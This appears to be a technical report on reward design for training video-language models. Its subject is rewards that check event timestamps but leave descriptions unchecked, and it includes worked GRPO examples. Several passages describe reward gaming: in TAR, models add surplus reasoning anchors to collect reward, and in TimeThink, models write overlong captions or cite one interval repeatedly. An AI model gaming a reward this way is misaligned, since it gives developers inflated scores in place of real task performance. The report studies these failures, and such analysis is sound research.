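# Video training rewards that check event timestamps but not event descriptions

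## How a model is scored for saying when and what

A video-language model is a neural network that takes in the frames of a video, sometimes with the sound, and writes text about them. Users often want one answer to give both the time of an event and a description of it. Developers usually train models to do this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, which tends to come second, the model writes several answers, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

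A program can check a model's timestamps with simple arithmetic if a person has already marked the correct times. Checking whether a description of the video is true is harder to reduce to arithmetic, so some training rewards compare the timestamps with annotations and score the descriptions loosely or not at all.

### Two tasks and a cooking video

*Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task now called dense video captioning, in which a model finds the events in a video and gives each a start time, an end time and a description. In the paper's example, a video of a man playing the piano, a single caption might mention the pianist and his audience but miss the woman who starts to sing and the man who later dances. *Video Description* (2018), a survey of the field, also distinguishes dense captioning, which produces a sentence for each event,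 from video captioning, which produces one sentence for the complete video.

Krishna and colleagues built ActivityNet Captions, a set of about 20,000 videos with 100,000 timed sentences, to train and test such systems. Crowd workers wrote a paragraph about a video, then marked the start and end of what each sentence describes. On average, a video has 3.65 sentences, and a sentence has 13.48 words and covers 36 seconds. Events may overlap, as when applause begins before the music stops.

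In temporal grounding, the reverse task, the model receives a sentence and has to find the interval of the video that matches it. An example query from *Time-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is "Find the segment where a person walks into the living room." The answer is a single pair of times, but the output may also include descriptions. Wang and colleagues train their model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the examples they use to prepare smaller models fill this reasoning with timed captions.

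In one example, an annotator has marked three events in a 50-second clip of a woman cooking, and a dense captioning model has returned three of its own.

| Annotated interval | Annotator's description | Model's interval | Model's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 s | A woman washes a tomato under the tap. | 0–10 s | A woman rinses a tomato at the sink. |
| 12–22 s | She slices the tomato on a wooden board. | 10–20 s | She cuts the tomato into slices. |
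| 26–46 s | She fries the slices in a pan. | 26–41 s | She cooks the tomato slices in a frying pan. |

The model writes its half of this table as text in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the timestamps and captions. In a grounding problem, the model would receive the same clip with one of the annotator's sentences, such as the one about slicing, and the correct answer would be 12 to 22 seconds.

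### Scoring the intervals

The standard measure of agreement between two intervals is temporal IoU, short for intersection over union: the length of their overlap divided by the length of their union. For a predicted interval from s to e and an annotated one from s′ to e′,

IoU = max(0, min(e, e′) − max(s, s′)) / (max(e, e′) − min(s, s′)).

The outer maximum sets the score to 0 when the intervals do not touch, and identical intervals score 1. For the slicing event, the model predicted 10 to 20 seconds against an annotated 12 to 22. The two intervals share 8 seconds (12 to 20) and together cover 12 seconds (10 to 22), so the IoU is 8/12, or 0.67. The washing event scores 8/10 and the frying event 15/20.

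This partial credit is one of the main reasons to use reinforcement learning here. Supervised fine-tuning treats a timestamp as text to copy, so it can penalize a near miss as heavily as a wild guess. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an event is annotated at 2 to 4 seconds and the model predicts 1.9 to 3.9. The fine-tuning loss would still be high, although the IoU is about 0.90. Their reward uses a stricter overlap score that also penalizes errors in the start and end times, but it still penalizes small misses only lightly.

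Some tolerance is fair because people also disagree about event boundaries. Krishna and colleagues collected two independent sets of annotations for each of their validation and test videos. On average, a sentence's interval had an IoU of 0.702 with the best-overlapping combination of sentences from the other annotator. This comparison is generous because it can join several sentences to improve the fit, but it still suggests that a model with an IoU of 0.67 matches the reference nearly as well as a second person might.

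With several events, the scorer must first match predictions to annotations. This is easy in the table because each predicted interval overlaps exactly one annotated event. If the model had instead split the frying into 26–38 s and 38–46 s, the pieces would overlap the annotated event at 0.60 and 0.40, and it would be unclear whether both should count.

The official scorer of the ActivityNet Challenge, a competition built around this dataset, pairs each predicted caption with every annotated one whose IoU with it reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, both halves of the frying event would count. *SODA*, by Fujita, Hirao and colleagues, shows how loose this matching can be with an example in which four annotated events and five predicted ones produce eleven pairs at a threshold of 0.5.

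They propose a one-to-one matching that respects the order of events. Sort both lists by start time, and let S[i][j] be the largest total IoU obtainable from the first i predictions and the first j annotations. Each entry follows from its neighbors:

S[i][j] = max( S[i−1][j], S[i][j−1], S[i−1][j−1] + IoU(i, j) ).

The first option leaves prediction i unpaired, the second leaves annotation j unpaired, and the third pairs the two. The last entry of the full table holds the best total, and tracing the choices backward gives the pairs. In the worked example, this keeps three of the eleven pairs, with a total IoU of 2.7. Ignoring order could add a fourth pair and raise the total to 3.2, but only by matching an earlier prediction to a later event. Some systems allow this. For instance, *TA-Prompting* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trains its event detector with the Hungarian algorithm, which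 finds the best one-to-one pairing in any order.

For the cut-up frying event, ordered matching keeps the 0.60 piece and leaves the other unmatched. The unmatched piece lowers precision, the share of predictions that have a good enough match, but doesn't change recall, the share of annotated events that have one. A common summary is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With ordered matching, the three-event output in the table scores 0.67 on this measure. The version with the split scores 0.50, even though its two pieces together cover the frying event perfectly. *TimeChat-Captioner* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) merges such pieces into one prediction before scoring the text, on the grounds that scene boundaries are inherently ambiguous.

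These choices affect the score. Once someone has made them, a fixed rule gives the score from the intervals. Applying the rule takes almost no compute, so it can score as many outputs as training requires.

### Scoring the words

An event's start and end times are two numbers, so the distance between a predicted interval and the annotated one is easy to measure. Descriptions are harder to compare because many differently worded sentences can be true of the same clip. If the annotator wrote "She slices the tomato on a wooden board," then "Someone cuts fruit into rounds" is also true of the clip but shares none of the annotator's eight words, while the false description "She slices the carrot on a wooden board" shares seven.

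The older caption metrics nevertheless work by comparing words with a human reference. Three matter most here.

**METEOR** (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) comes from machine translation. It matches single words between the output and the reference, including words that share a stem or a meaning, and combines precision, recall and a measure of word order into one score. It can therefore match "cuts" with "slices", but it barely penalizes the carrot error because only one word in the caption fails to match.

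**CIDEr** compares sequences of one to four words in a model's description with those in the reference, and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset, so "tomato" counts for more than "the". A true description still scores poorly if its wording differs from the reference.

**SODA_c** is the version of their metric that Fujita and colleagues recommend. It multiplies each pair's IoU by its METEOR score and finds the ordered matching with the largest total. A pair with a METEOR score of 0.30 and an IoU of 0.67 contributes 0.20. SODA_c then converts the total to an F-measure, which falls when the model writes too many or too few captions. The metric combines wording and timing, but it scores the wording with METEOR, so it has the same weakness in the carrot example.

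The official scorer lacked even this penalty for excess. Fujita and colleagues tested a system that wrote an average of 228 captions per video, where human annotators had written three or four. The official METEOR-based score was 4.10 percent when they sampled only as many captions as the reference had, and 4.19 percent when they kept them all. SODA_c fell from 4.02 to 0.63 with the same change. In a small comparison of two systems on 50 videos, SODA_c matched crowd workers' preferences 76 percent of the time, and the official scorer matched them 66 percent of the time.

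Zhang, Song and Jin (2022), in *Unifying Event Detection and Captioning as Sequence Generation via Pre-Training*, deliberately damaged a system's output. Their harshest alteration cut average event recall from 59.00 to 20.63 percent. The official METEOR score nevertheless rose from 7.33 to 8.52, so training a model to maximize that score would have rewarded the worse output. Both versions of SODA that they tried fell. CIDEr also fell, from 26.92 to 14.94, although it had risen slightly under one of the milder alterations.

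These metrics remain in use. *Follow the Saliency* (2026), a dense captioning paper, reports CIDEr, METEOR and the related word-sequence metric BLEU at four IoU thresholds, together with SODA_c. Its test videos are labeled with short sentences or tags, for which word matching is at least a plausible proxy. Newer models write much longer descriptions. Yao and colleagues collected human annotations that average 995 words per video and cover sound, dialogue and camera work as well as events, and they consider word-sequence metrics unsuitable for such text.

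A low score on any of these metrics can also come from two different faults. A hallucination is a statement that the video does not support, such as the carrot. An omission is something important that the description leaves out. "She stands at the counter" contains no false word, but it leaves out the slicing, which is the whole event. A metric can catch one fault and miss the other. In SodaM, the metric of Yao and colleagues, a judge model (a language model that scores another model's text) checks how many annotated details a caption covers, so an omission lowers the score but an invented detail may not.

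### How GRPO turns a score into training

*Time-R1* and *TimeChat-Captioner* both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that converts rewards into changes in the model, whatever the rewards measure. GRPO compares a model's outputs with one another, so developers don't need the second network that older methods train to predict rewards. One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The model receives one input, here a video and an instruction, and samples a group of G different outputs.
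2. The reward function gives each output a single number, r₁ to r_G. If the reward has several parts, the program adds them up first, usually with weights.
3. GRPO computes an advantage for each output, which is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Many versions clip this step, which limits how much a single update can gain from changing an output's probability.
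5. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started. It is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the current model's output probabilities differ from those of a frozen reference copy.

Suppose four outputs earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The advantages depend only on differences within the group. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that when all outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update.

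The drift penalty is optional, and Singh and colleagues leave it out of their main experiments. When developers use it, it keeps the wording close to the starting model's, whether or not that wording is accurate, because the penalty doesn't compare it with the video.

Step 4 matters most for a reward that covers only part of an output, because GRPO applies one advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output. *DRACO* (2026), which proposes a finer-grained method for training agents, describes the advantage as a multiplier on each token's update. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, and a negative one makes it less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that when the reward arrives only for the finished output, the advantage does not depend on a token's position. Irrelevant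 filler therefore gets the same reinforcement as the step that earned the reward. Good steps can also be penalized along with a bad one, as in Singh and colleagues' example of a mathematical solution that goes wrong only in its last line.

Some methods credit each step separately, but they can take a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues tried one on mathematics problems with a small language model. Estimating the value of the steps used 91 percent of all generated tokens, and at an equal token budget the model scored 14.3 percentage points lower than one trained with plain GRPO.

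In dense captioning, uniform credit applies the reward for a few timestamps to every token in the output. Timestamps make up only 0.7 percent of the output in Yao and colleagues' task. If the reward for such an output depended only on the timestamps, training would also make the other tokens, more than 99 percent of the output, more or less likely, even though they had no effect on the reward.

### Two outputs, one score

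Return to the cooking clip, and let the model sample two outputs with the same intervals.

| Interval | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | A woman rinses a tomato at the sink. | A man fills a kettle at the sink. |
| 10–20 s | She cuts the tomato into slices. | He butters a piece of toast. |
| 26–41 s | She cooks the tomato slices in a frying pan. | He drinks his tea at the table. |

The descriptions in output A are true, while those in output B are all hallucinated. A timestamp reward, the part of a training score that compares predicted intervals with annotated ones, might take the mean IoU of the matched pairs. For output A, that is the mean of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.75, or 0.74, and output B gets the same score. A different threshold or matching rule would change both scores equally, because the calculation does not use the descriptions. Only a text reward, a part of the score that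 depends on the content of the descriptions, could give the two outputs different scores.

If outputs A and B are in a group of four and the other two outputs each receive 0.50, the average reward is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.12. A and B each receive an advantage of +1, so GRPO makes the sentences about the kettle and the toast more likely, along with those about the tomato. If one of the other two outputs describes the clip truthfully but gives inaccurate timestamps, its advantage is −1, and its true sentences become less likely. If the group contained only A and B, their equal rewards would give both an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from the reward.

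We can't conclude much from one group. Over thousands of videos, true descriptions may tend to come with good intervals, since a model that has recognized the slicing is better placed to say when it starts. Cheng and colleagues attribute some of the unfaithful descriptions in current models to inaccurate timestamps and to relying on what usually follows in language instead of on the video. If they are right, training a model to find the right seconds could also improve its descriptions. But a model might also learn to find the right seconds while its descriptions stay the same or get worse.

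In this report, a hybrid reward is one that compares timestamps with annotations but scores the text loosely or not at all. Does checking only the timestamps improve the descriptions, leave them unchanged, or produce well-timed text that the video does not support?

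## Published rewards and what they leave unchecked

An early use of reinforcement learning for dense captioning rewarded the words and left the timing alone. Mun, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Streamlined Dense Video Captioning*, used separate networks to find events and to describe them. The networks that found events learned from annotated intervals by ordinary supervised training. Only the captioning network went on to reinforcement learning, where each caption earned

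R = [f(caption, reference) − f(baseline, reference)] + [f(all captions, all references) − f(all baselines, all references)].

Here f is a similarity score based on METEOR and CIDEr, and the baseline is the caption the same network writes when given the annotated interval instead of the detected one. The first bracket covers a single event, and the second covers the whole video to encourage captions that fit together as a story.

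This training raised the METEOR score from 6.92 to 8.82. Event recall and precision stayed at 55.58 and 57.57 percent because reinforcement learning did not change the networks that set the event times. METEOR was part of the reward, so the gain means that the captions moved closer to the reference wording, not necessarily that they became more accurate.

In current video-language models, one network generates both the timestamps and the text, so a reward for either can change the other. Most of the recipes below check the timestamps. They train mainly for grounding and question answering, and none trains a dense captioner with a reward for timestamps alone. The unscored text is usually reasoning that the model generates before its answer, but this reasoning often describes events in the video, so it can be false in the same way as a caption.

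### Free reasoning, scored intervals

Time-R1, the grounding model of Wang and colleagues, has one of the simplest rewards: an overlap score plus a format score. The prompt asks the model to write out its thinking, including time ranges, and then to give one start time and one end time. The format score is 1 if the output follows this layout and 0 if it doesn't. For a video of length T, a predicted interval from s to e and an annotated one from s′ to e′, the overlap score is

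tIoU = IoU × (1 − |s − s′| / T) × (1 − |e − e′| / T).

The extra factors penalize boundary errors that plain IoU treats too lightly when an event fills most of the video. If an event lasts for all of a 30-second clip and the model predicts 10 to 25 seconds, the IoU is 15/30, or 0.5, although the start is 10 seconds late and the end 5 seconds early. These errors are 1/3 and 1/6 of the video's length, so the score becomes 0.5 × 2/3 × 5/6, or 0.28, while a perfect prediction still scores 1.

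The stricter score helped only with longer training. On the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, the share of predictions with an IoU above 0.7 fell from 13.2 to 12.9 percent when they switched to the stricter score in a short run, but rose from 14.2 to 16.4 percent when they trained over several passes through the data.

Neither part of the reward depends on what the reasoning claims. In one of the paper's examples, the query is about a person sitting on a couch, and the model's reasoning adds that the person is holding a phone. The reward would be the same if there were no phone. In another example, the reasoning repeats the query and adds the times.

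The reasoning has some effect on the intervals. With the drift penalty, the mean IoU was 28.6 percent for a model trained to reason and 27.7 for one trained to answer directly. Without the penalty, the reasoning version reached 29.1 but often skipped its reasoning, so the format score evidently wasn't enough to keep the model writing it. Wang and colleagues kept the penalty so that the reasoning would stay readable. They also found that smaller models, with about 3 billion parameters, often produced unintelligible or hallucinated reasoning when trained only with reinforcement learning, so they first fine-tuned these models on 150 examples.

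In *VideoChat-R1*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) reward grounding with plain IoU plus a format score, and object tracking with the same formula applied to boxes instead of intervals. They also compared training with and without reasoning. On Charades-STA, a set of indoor activity videos that supplied the training data, the mean IoU was 59.3 percent with reasoning and 58.7 without. On ActivityNet videos, which the model had not trained on, it was 30.7 with reasoning and 31.9 without. If reasoning makes so little difference to the intervals, rewarding the intervals can put only weak pressure on the model to reason accurately.

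### Checking the times inside the reasoning

Some designers have also checked the timestamps in the reasoning to try to tie it to the video. This still checks only numbers, not the sentences around them.

In *MUSEG*, Luo, Lou and colleagues (2025) examined 50 queries that each matched a single segment and judged that a model could answer 15 of them just by recognizing a key object, without following the order of events. They found only 4 such shortcuts among 50 queries that matched several segments. Their training data therefore mixes both kinds, and their reward has to score a list of intervals.

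It does so in two ways and takes the average. The global score adds up all the overlaps between annotated and predicted segments and divides by the total time that the two lists cover together. The local score sorts both lists by start time, pairs them in order and averages a softened IoU over the pairs:

NGIoU = ½ × (1 + IoU − gap / span).

The span is the shortest interval that contains both segments, and the gap is the part of the span that neither segment covers. This gives the model some credit when the segments are close but don't overlap. An unmatched segment scores 0.

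In the earlier cooking clip, suppose the query is about the woman handling the raw tomato. The annotated segments are 0–8 and 12–22 seconds, and the model predicts 0–10 and 10–20. The overlaps total 16 seconds out of 22, so the global score is 0.73. The pairs score 0.90 and 0.83, for a local score of 0.87, and the reward is 0.80. If the model had instead returned one interval from 0 to 22 seconds, the global score would have risen to 0.82, but the local score would have dropped to 0.34 because one annotated segment would have had no partner. The reward would have been 0.58.

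MUSEG adds a timestamp term that equals 1 if every time in the final answer also appears in the reasoning. The paper's formula reverses this condition, but its text is clear. A model could satisfy the condition by writing that a man fills a kettle from 0 to 10 seconds and butters toast from 10 to 20. Luo and colleagues use the term for the first 400 training steps and drop it for the next 500. In their preliminary experiments, it helped early on but later lowered performance, possibly because it kept the model from finding other ways to reason.

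MUSEG's training included no captioning, yet on the dense captioning part of the E.T. Bench benchmark, the similarity between the model's sentences and the references rose from 16.2 to 23.7. A simpler version, trained on the same data with only the global and format scores, reached 23.5, so the extra terms added almost nothing to this gain. Checking intervals seems to have brought the captions closer to the references, but these figures don't measure whether the model made fewer false statements.

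Guo, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *TAR*, make the model commit to several intervals as it reasons. At each "anchor" it writes its current best guess, and the last anchor has to match the final answer. The total reward is a format score, a soft IoU for the answer and a score for the anchors. Soft IoU is ordinary IoU without the rule that sets negative values to 0. If the event runs from 3.4 to 12.2 seconds and the model predicts 15.4 to 18.0, ordinary IoU is 0, while soft IoU is about −0.22 and would be lower still for a more distant guess. The anchor score is

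Σ i × sIoUᵢ + β × Σ δᵢ − γ × (k − k*)².

The first sum gives later anchors more weight. In the second, δᵢ is +1 if anchor i is more accurate than the one before it and −1 otherwise. The last term penalizes any difference between the number of anchors written, k, and a target number, k*. Guo and colleagues set β to 1 and γ to 5.

The penalty is meant to stop the model from collecting reward by adding anchors. Suppose the target is three anchors and the model writes three, with soft IoUs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 4.0 and the two improvements add 2, for a total of 6.0. A fourth anchor that repeated the third would raise the total to 8.2 without the penalty but lower it to 3.2 with the penalty. The ablation suggests that the model would otherwise add anchors for reward. Without the penalty, it wrote too many, and its mean IoU on Charades-STA was 41.1 percent, against 61.1 percent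 for the full reward.

Guo and colleagues argue that anchors force the model to look back at the video, because it can't improve an interval by continuing its own text. This is plausible, but the reward only requires more accurate timestamps. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 186,000 outputs with a lightly trained model and kept 30,000, selecting for high reward and for anchors that grew steadily more accurate. So the model learned to imitate reasoning that had been checked for its timestamps and format, but not for what its sentences said.

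TimeThink applies the idea to questions about videos as well as to grounding. The model reasons in steps, and each step cites an interval and says what can be seen there. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TimeThink*, score step k by its best overlap with any of the intervals that contain evidence for the answer:

R_clue(k) = max over g of IoU(pₖ, g),

where pₖ is the cited interval and g runs over the evidence intervals. They say explicitly that the score depends on the interval and not on the text. By this formula, a model could also cite one correct interval at every step and earn the top score each time.

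This method assigns credit more finely than plain GRPO. Each reasoning token gets the advantage of the whole output, which depends on the final answer and the format, plus half the advantage of its own step. Each step includes the stated observation, so rewarding a well-chosen interval makes the model more likely to generate the observation attached to it, whether or not that observation is true.

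The ablation compares this reward with three alternatives. The Charades-STA column gives mean IoU, a measure of grounding, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers on three question-answering benchmarks.

| Reward | Charades-STA | VideoMME | MLVU | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 49.3 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 49.6 |
| Plus 1 or 0 per step, by an IoU threshold | 51.1 | 63.7 | 65.0 | 50.5 |
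| Plus mean IoU with all evidence intervals | 52.9 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 51.2 |
| Plus best IoU with any evidence interval | 54.3 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 51.7 |

Scoring the cited intervals improved grounding by 5 points and answers by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Li and colleagues describe both alternative step rewards as open to gaming, but their objection to the threshold version is that it is too coarse to refine boundaries. The mean version reduced a step's reward for every evidence interval the step missed, and the model wrote excessively long captions to cover everything, even though the reward was computed only from intervals.

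None of these benchmarks measures whether the stated observations are true. The paper instead gives a few examples in which TimeThink's reasoning matches the video and the baseline's does not. The evidence intervals are also approximate, because a program cut each video at its shot changes and a larger model rated each clip's relevance to the question.

### Adding a checked answer

A multiple-choice answer is text that a program can check exactly. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Tuning for VideoLLMs*, use this in a recipe called Temporal-RLT, which has a separate reward for each of three tasks:

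- Multiple-choice questions: format + accuracy
- Grounding: format + IoU
- Questions that also ask for the supporting interval: format + ½ × (accuracy + IoU)

Accuracy is 1 for the correct option and 0 for any other. In the combined task, if format is worth 1 point, a correct answer with an IoU of 0.6 earns 1.8, and a wrong answer with the same interval earns 1.3. This reward can separate some outputs that a timestamp reward would score equally. But it still doesn't check the reasoning before the answer, and a lucky guess earns as much as a correct answer based on the video.

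On NExT-GQA, a benchmark for this combined task, mean IoU rose from 20.2 to 37.3 percent and accuracy from 77.2 to 78.7 percent. Supervised fine-tuning reached a mean IoU of only 28.3 percent and lowered accuracy to 70.6 percent. Part of the gain may come from the choice of data. Li and colleagues ran the starting model several times on each of 490,000 examples and kept 32,000, mostly those on which its outputs differed enough in quality for GRPO to learn from them.

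VideoChat-R1 adds accuracy and IoU at full weight for the same kind of question, and its ablation includes a run that rewards only the answer. Before training, the model answered 59.5 percent of NExT-GQA questions correctly, with a mean IoU of 15.4 percent. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy to 70.2 percent, but IoU only to 16.2 percent. When Li and colleagues also rewarded the interval, IoU reached 35.1 percent and accuracy was 68.7 percent. Without the interval reward, IoU barely improved, even though a model that can answer a question should be able to roughly locate the evidence. The paper has no matching test that rewards only the interval, so we can't assume that accuracy would also barely improve in that case.

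### Scoring text against a reference

Other recipes score open-ended text by its resemblance to a reference. *VidChain* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains dense captioning models on the metrics that researchers use to evaluate them. The model works in steps, first giving the number of events and then their times and captions. It is trained both with the times before the captions and with the captions before the times.

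Instead of GRPO, VidChain uses a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs. For each step after the first, the model writes three responses. A program scores them and forms pairs, with the higher-scoring response w preferred to the lower-scoring l. Training then minimizes

−log σ( β × [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favor w over l more strongly than the reference copy does. Pairs with nearly equal scores are unreliable, so Lee and colleagues discard those whose gap is below a threshold, such as 10 points.

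In principle, the method ranks captions by METEOR, times by IoU and the complete output by SODA_c. In practice, it uses SODA_c for all three, because SODA_c reduces to METEOR when the times are already correct. On ActivityNet Captions, training on these rankings raised the better of the two models, which writes captions first, from 7.7 to 8.8 in SODA_c and from 8.5 to 8.8 in METEOR. Further supervised training on the preferred responses alone left SODA_c at 7.7.

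SODA_c would score the tomato captions and the kettle captions differently, so VidChain fixes the largest flaw in a timestamp reward. But METEOR scores the carrot caption higher than the true one about cutting fruit into rounds, so a model trained on that pair would learn to prefer the carrot caption.

*MOSS-ChatV* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model of the same name to predict what will happen next in a video. It adds together three rewards: answer accuracy, format, and similarity to a reference explanation. The similarity reward is based on word overlap. A program splits the model's reasoning and the reference into sentences, and the distance between two sentences is 1 minus their average ROUGE score, which measures shared words, shared word pairs and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Subsequence dynamic time warping then finds the stretch of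 the model's reasoning that best matches the reference from beginning to end. The similarity reward is exp(−α × D), where D is the total distance along this match and α sets how quickly the reward falls as D increases.

The false carrot sentence scores even higher here. It shares 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 word pairs and a common sequence of 7 words with the reference, "She slices the tomato on a wooden board." Its average ROUGE is 0.82, so its distance is 0.18. The true sentence, "Someone cuts fruit into rounds," shares no words with the reference, so its distance is 1. With α at 1, the false sentence would earn 0.84 and the true one 0.37.

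"Time warping" refers to the order of the sentences, and no part of the reward compares a timestamp with the video. The algorithm also doesn't penalize sentences outside the matched stretch. Tao and colleagues intend this to leave room for exploration, but it also lets a model add false statements before or after a good match without lowering its reward. On their own test set, accuracy rose from 67 percent to about 87 percent, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the reasoning as more consistent. The reward also includes answer accuracy, so these results don't isolate the effect of word overlap.

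A judge model can compare captions by meaning rather than wording. In a separate experiment for VideoChat-R1, Li and colleagues had a language model list the events in a reference caption and check how many of them the new caption implied. The reward was that share plus a format score. It did not penalize invented events, yet precision on the captioning benchmark DREAM-1K rose from 33.8 to 45.4 percent, more than recall, which rose from 27.9 to 33.1. The captions had no timestamps, and Li and colleagues did not use this reward to train the final VideoChat-R1 model.

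### Why designers leave the text alone

Designers most often give cost as their reason. Guo and colleagues object to rewards that need a larger model to read every piece of reasoning, and Tao and colleagues chose word overlap to avoid that expense. Lee and colleagues make the same argument against using human annotators and proprietary models for VidChain. Their longest preference-training run took nine hours on eight GPUs.

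Rewards for caption content can also be noisy. Li and colleagues write in *VideoChat-R1* that a program can't simply compare an open-ended caption with a reference. They split captions into events because a judge model's criteria would otherwise be too uncertain, but they still say the resulting reward is not entirely rigorous.

Designers also worry that a text score would make the reasoning rigid. Guo and colleagues expect a model trained with such a score to fall back on template sentences like "The person is doing [Action]." They had a judge model rate reasoning from different training recipes, and the results only partly support this expectation. They report that TAR's reasoning is more faithful to the video than Time-R1's, but the advantage they report over Video-VER, which does score the reasoning, is greater autonomy rather than faithfulness.

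A single timestamped interval is also harder to game than a description. Li and colleagues point out in *TimeThink* that a model can't raise its IoU just by widening an interval, because the union grows too. Gaming gets easier when a reward adds up scores for many intervals, as TAR's surplus anchors showed.

These are good reasons to prefer a timestamp reward when the user wants only the interval. They matter less in dense captioning, where the user reads the text. For this reason, some newer recipes use a judge model despite its drawbacks. One of them, TimeChat-Captioner, rewards both timing and content.

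The table below also records where the text appears relative to the timestamps. A model writes from left to right, so only text that comes before a timestamp can influence it.

| Recipe | Timestamp check | Text check | Position of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamlined captioning, by Mun and colleagues | None in the reward | METEOR and CIDEr against reference captions | After |
| Time-R1, by Wang and colleagues | IoU with penalties for boundary errors | Format only | Before |
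| VideoChat-R1 for grounding, by Li and colleagues | IoU | Format only | Before, if the model reasons |
| MUSEG, by Luo and colleagues | Overlap across several segments; early in training, times in the answer must recur in the reasoning | Format only | Before |
| TAR, by Guo and colleagues | Soft IoU for the answer and each anchor | Format only | Before and between anchors |
| TimeThink, by Li and colleagues | Best IoU for each cited interval | Final answer and format; observations unchecked | Around each cited interval |
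| Temporal-RLT, by Li and colleagues | IoU | Multiple-choice answer and format; reasoning unchecked | Before |
| VidChain, by Lee and colleagues | IoU, within SODA_c | METEOR, within SODA_c | Before or after |
| MOSS-ChatV, by Tao and colleagues | None | Answer, format and word overlap with reference reasoning | No scored timestamps |

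## What theory predicts for words that earn no reward

A timestamp reward never compares a description with the video, but GRPO still makes every word of the description more or less likely. The effect depends mostly on whether the description comes before or after its timestamps. If it comes after, its words can't change the reward, and over many updates the changes in their probability should average out to zero. If it comes before, training favors words that help the model find the right seconds, whether or not they are true. These conclusions, and the others about captions below, come from reasoning about the GRPO formula with invented numbers, not from experiments.

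### One update on four outputs

Suppose a model has to find and describe only the slicing event in the cooking clip, which the annotator marked at 12 to 22 seconds. It samples four outputs, and the reward for each is its IoU.

| Interval | Reward | Advantage | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–20 s | 0.8 | +1.34 | She slices a carrot. |
| 16–22 s | 0.6 | +0.45 | She stands at the counter. |
| 18–22 s | 0.4 | −0.45 | She slices a tomato. |
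| 12–14 s | 0.2 | −1.34 | She peels an onion. |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22. The false sentence about the carrot gets the largest advantage because it accompanies the best interval. The true sentence about the tomato accompanies a poor interval, so this update makes it less likely. Adding a text reward of 1 point for each true description would change the advantages to −0.37, +1.10, +0.73 and −1.46. The update would then make the carrot sentence less likely and the tomato sentence more likely, although the largest advantage would go to the sentence about the counter, which is true but leaves out the slicing.

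*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) proposes correcting such misplaced credit by identifying which tokens matter to each reward and putting most of the advantage on them. With a timestamp reward, this would concentrate the update on the timestamps and avoid penalizing the tomato sentence, but it wouldn't make the model more likely to write true sentences.

The size of the push is also a poor measure of how good an interval is. If the four rewards were 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this division for giving extra weight to questions on which the outputs score almost alike. Two human annotators disagree about event boundaries by far more than 0.03, so a meaningless difference in reward can still push the descriptions as strongly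 as a large one.

### Why the pushes cancel when the words come last

A single update can reinforce a false description, but training won't necessarily do so consistently. Suppose the model has just written "12–20 s" and now writes "tomato" with probability 0.7 or "carrot" with probability 0.3. The interval has already determined the reward, so the advantage is +1.34 for either word.

We can measure the push on the log-odds of "carrot", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "tomato". When the model samples "carrot", the update raises the log-odds in proportion to 1.34 × 0.7, or 0.94. When it samples "tomato", the update lowers them in proportion to 1.34 × 0.3, or 0.40. The average push is

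0.3 × 0.94 − 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.

The rarer word gets a bigger push on fewer occasions, and the two effects cancel. The same happens with any number of possible descriptions and with a negative advantage. If A is the advantage and π(w) is the probability of description w given the video and the timestamps, the average update is

Σ π(w) × A × ∇ log π(w) = A × ∇ Σ π(w) = A × ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, calls this result the expected grad-log-prob lemma. Liu and colleagues use the same step to show that subtracting an average reward doesn't bias training.

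When an output covers one event and ends with its description, a timestamp reward does not systematically push the model toward true or false descriptions. This assumes that the outputs come from the current model, that clipping is inactive and that every token in every output has the same weight. Even under these conditions, the wording of the descriptions can change in other ways.

One cause is sampling noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update into a part due to that token's own contribution to the reward and a part due to other tokens, which the paper treats as noise. A description that comes after all the timestamps contributes nothing to the reward, so its whole update is noise. This noise has no preferred direction, but it won't cancel exactly over a limited number of updates, so two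 training runs could end up with different wording.

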